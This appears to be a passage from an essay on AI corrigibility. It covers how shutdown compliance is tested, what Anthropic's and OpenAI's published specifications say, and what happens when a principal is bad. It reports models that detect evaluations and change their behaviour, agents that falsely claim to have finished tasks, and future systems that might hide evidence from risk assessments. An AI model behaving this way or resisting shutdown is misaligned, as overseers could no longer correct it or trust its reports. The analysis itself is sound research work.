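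Showing that a system complies is difficult on either account. The theorems about shutdown hold for agents that meet certain conditions, but a developer cannot tell by inspecting a trained model whether it meets them, so it has to run trials. If a model accepts shutdown in 299 trials out of 299, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it resists less than 1% of the time. With 20,000 stop commands a year across all customers, that would still allow almost 200 failures. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in trials as in use, but Rost notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. He adds that full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this problem.

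A model's reports about its own conduct are also weak evidence. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to choose between a safe and a risky action, it chose the risky one 13.5% of the time, but it took the risky action 20% of the time when it had to act in the full situation. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, several agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed they had not. An inspector checking whether an agent has stopped should therefore look at its processes and accounts, and disregard any message from the agent saying it has.

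### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, its Claude models should not undermine legitimate human oversight. A model may disagree, and may refuse to take part in something it considers seriously wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere or resist retraining or shutdown. Anthropic's reason is that imperfect training might give a model bad values without anyone noticing, including the model itself, and people need to be able to correct it.

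Unlike most of the technical literature, the constitution also specifies who the principal is. It lists Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users, and gives Anthropic's official processes the final say where they disagree about safety. It bases this on current laws and norms, which make Anthropic responsible for training and overseeing the model, rather than on any special wisdom of the company. The technical account therefore relies on the law to determine which principal is legitimate.

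The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank OpenAI's own rules above instructions from businesses that use its models, and those above instructions from users. They tell models not to adopt goals of their own, such as preserving themselves, evading shutdown or accumulating resources. For long independent tasks, they also call for an agreed scope with a time or condition at which the model must stop unless someone renews its permission, much like a chip that needs a regular licence to keep working.

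These documents state how developers want their models to behave, but a model may not behave that way. Written instructions alone seem to have a limited effect. Chen and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-4.1's instructions telling it to avoid legally or ethically questionable behaviour. The share of runs with a risky action fell only from 20% to 17%, because the sentence prevented some risky actions but apparently led to others. Developers also train their models on such principles, and training may work better than instructions alone.

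The companies' separate safety frameworks suggest that they do not rely on good dispositions alone. OpenAI's framework proposes to contain a misaligned model by isolating it and restricting its permissions, much as Perez recommends. Anthropic's framework warns that future AI systems might do much of the analysis behind Anthropic's risk assessments and be able to obscure the evidence, and it recommends very high standards of evidence in that case. Perez considers this a poor answer, since a system that can obscure evidence might also be able to make the evidence appear to meet the standard.

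### What if the principal is bad?

A system that accepts every correction will accept corrections from a bad principal too. Suppose a minister orders the welfare agency to suspend payments to people who have criticised the government. Some caseworkers would refuse, and others might tell a journalist, but a fully obedient system would suspend the payments immediately.

One reply is that corrigibility does not require full obedience. An agent can refuse to suspend the payments and still let people switch it off, which is roughly Anthropic's position in its constitution. A bad principal who can only stop a system is usually less dangerous than one who can make it do anything, although stopping a system that pays benefits would also hurt people.

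This reply is incomplete because correction includes retraining. If the system refuses, the minister could have it retrained until it complies, or replace it with one that does. He could not do that to two hundred caseworkers in a week. The constitution deals with part of the problem. It directs the model to withdraw its help and become passive if someone steals it or bypasses Anthropic's official processes. But even then the model should not resist retraining or shutdown, so a thief who can retrain it may still get what he wants.

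Defenders of corrigibility can answer that a system which resisted bad principals would be worse, because it would make mistakes in recognising them. Suppose 20 of 2,000 stop commands come from bad principals, and the system judges 95% of all commands correctly. It would resist 19 of the bad commands, but also 99 of the 1,980 legitimate ones. People could also exploit its judgement. The researcher who invented a dangerous man got Ash to spread a false accusation, and someone could also invent evidence that an agent's honest owner was a criminal. This seems a good argument while developers cannot check a model's judgement, though obeying one bad command might do more harm than resisting many legitimate ones.

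The better protection is probably to limit what any principal can do alone. Corrigibility is only one of Rost's six requirements for governing AI. Another is non-domination, meaning that nobody should have unchecked power to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives. He rates the software that predicts reoffending for US courts as adequate on corrigibility, because courts and states can restrict or replace it, but strained on non-domination, because defendants cannot inspect it or effectively challenge its use. The power to correct a system protects whoever holds it, but may not help the people the system judges.

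A developer or legislator could respond by making a system easy to stop but hard to change. One authorised person might be enough to halt the fraud system, while retraining it or changing its rules would require the agreement of several independent parties and leave a record that claimants' lawyers could see. The minister could then switch the system off but not quietly turn it against his critics. This would not help much against a government that controlled all those parties, but an agent's own scruples would probably not last long against such a government either.
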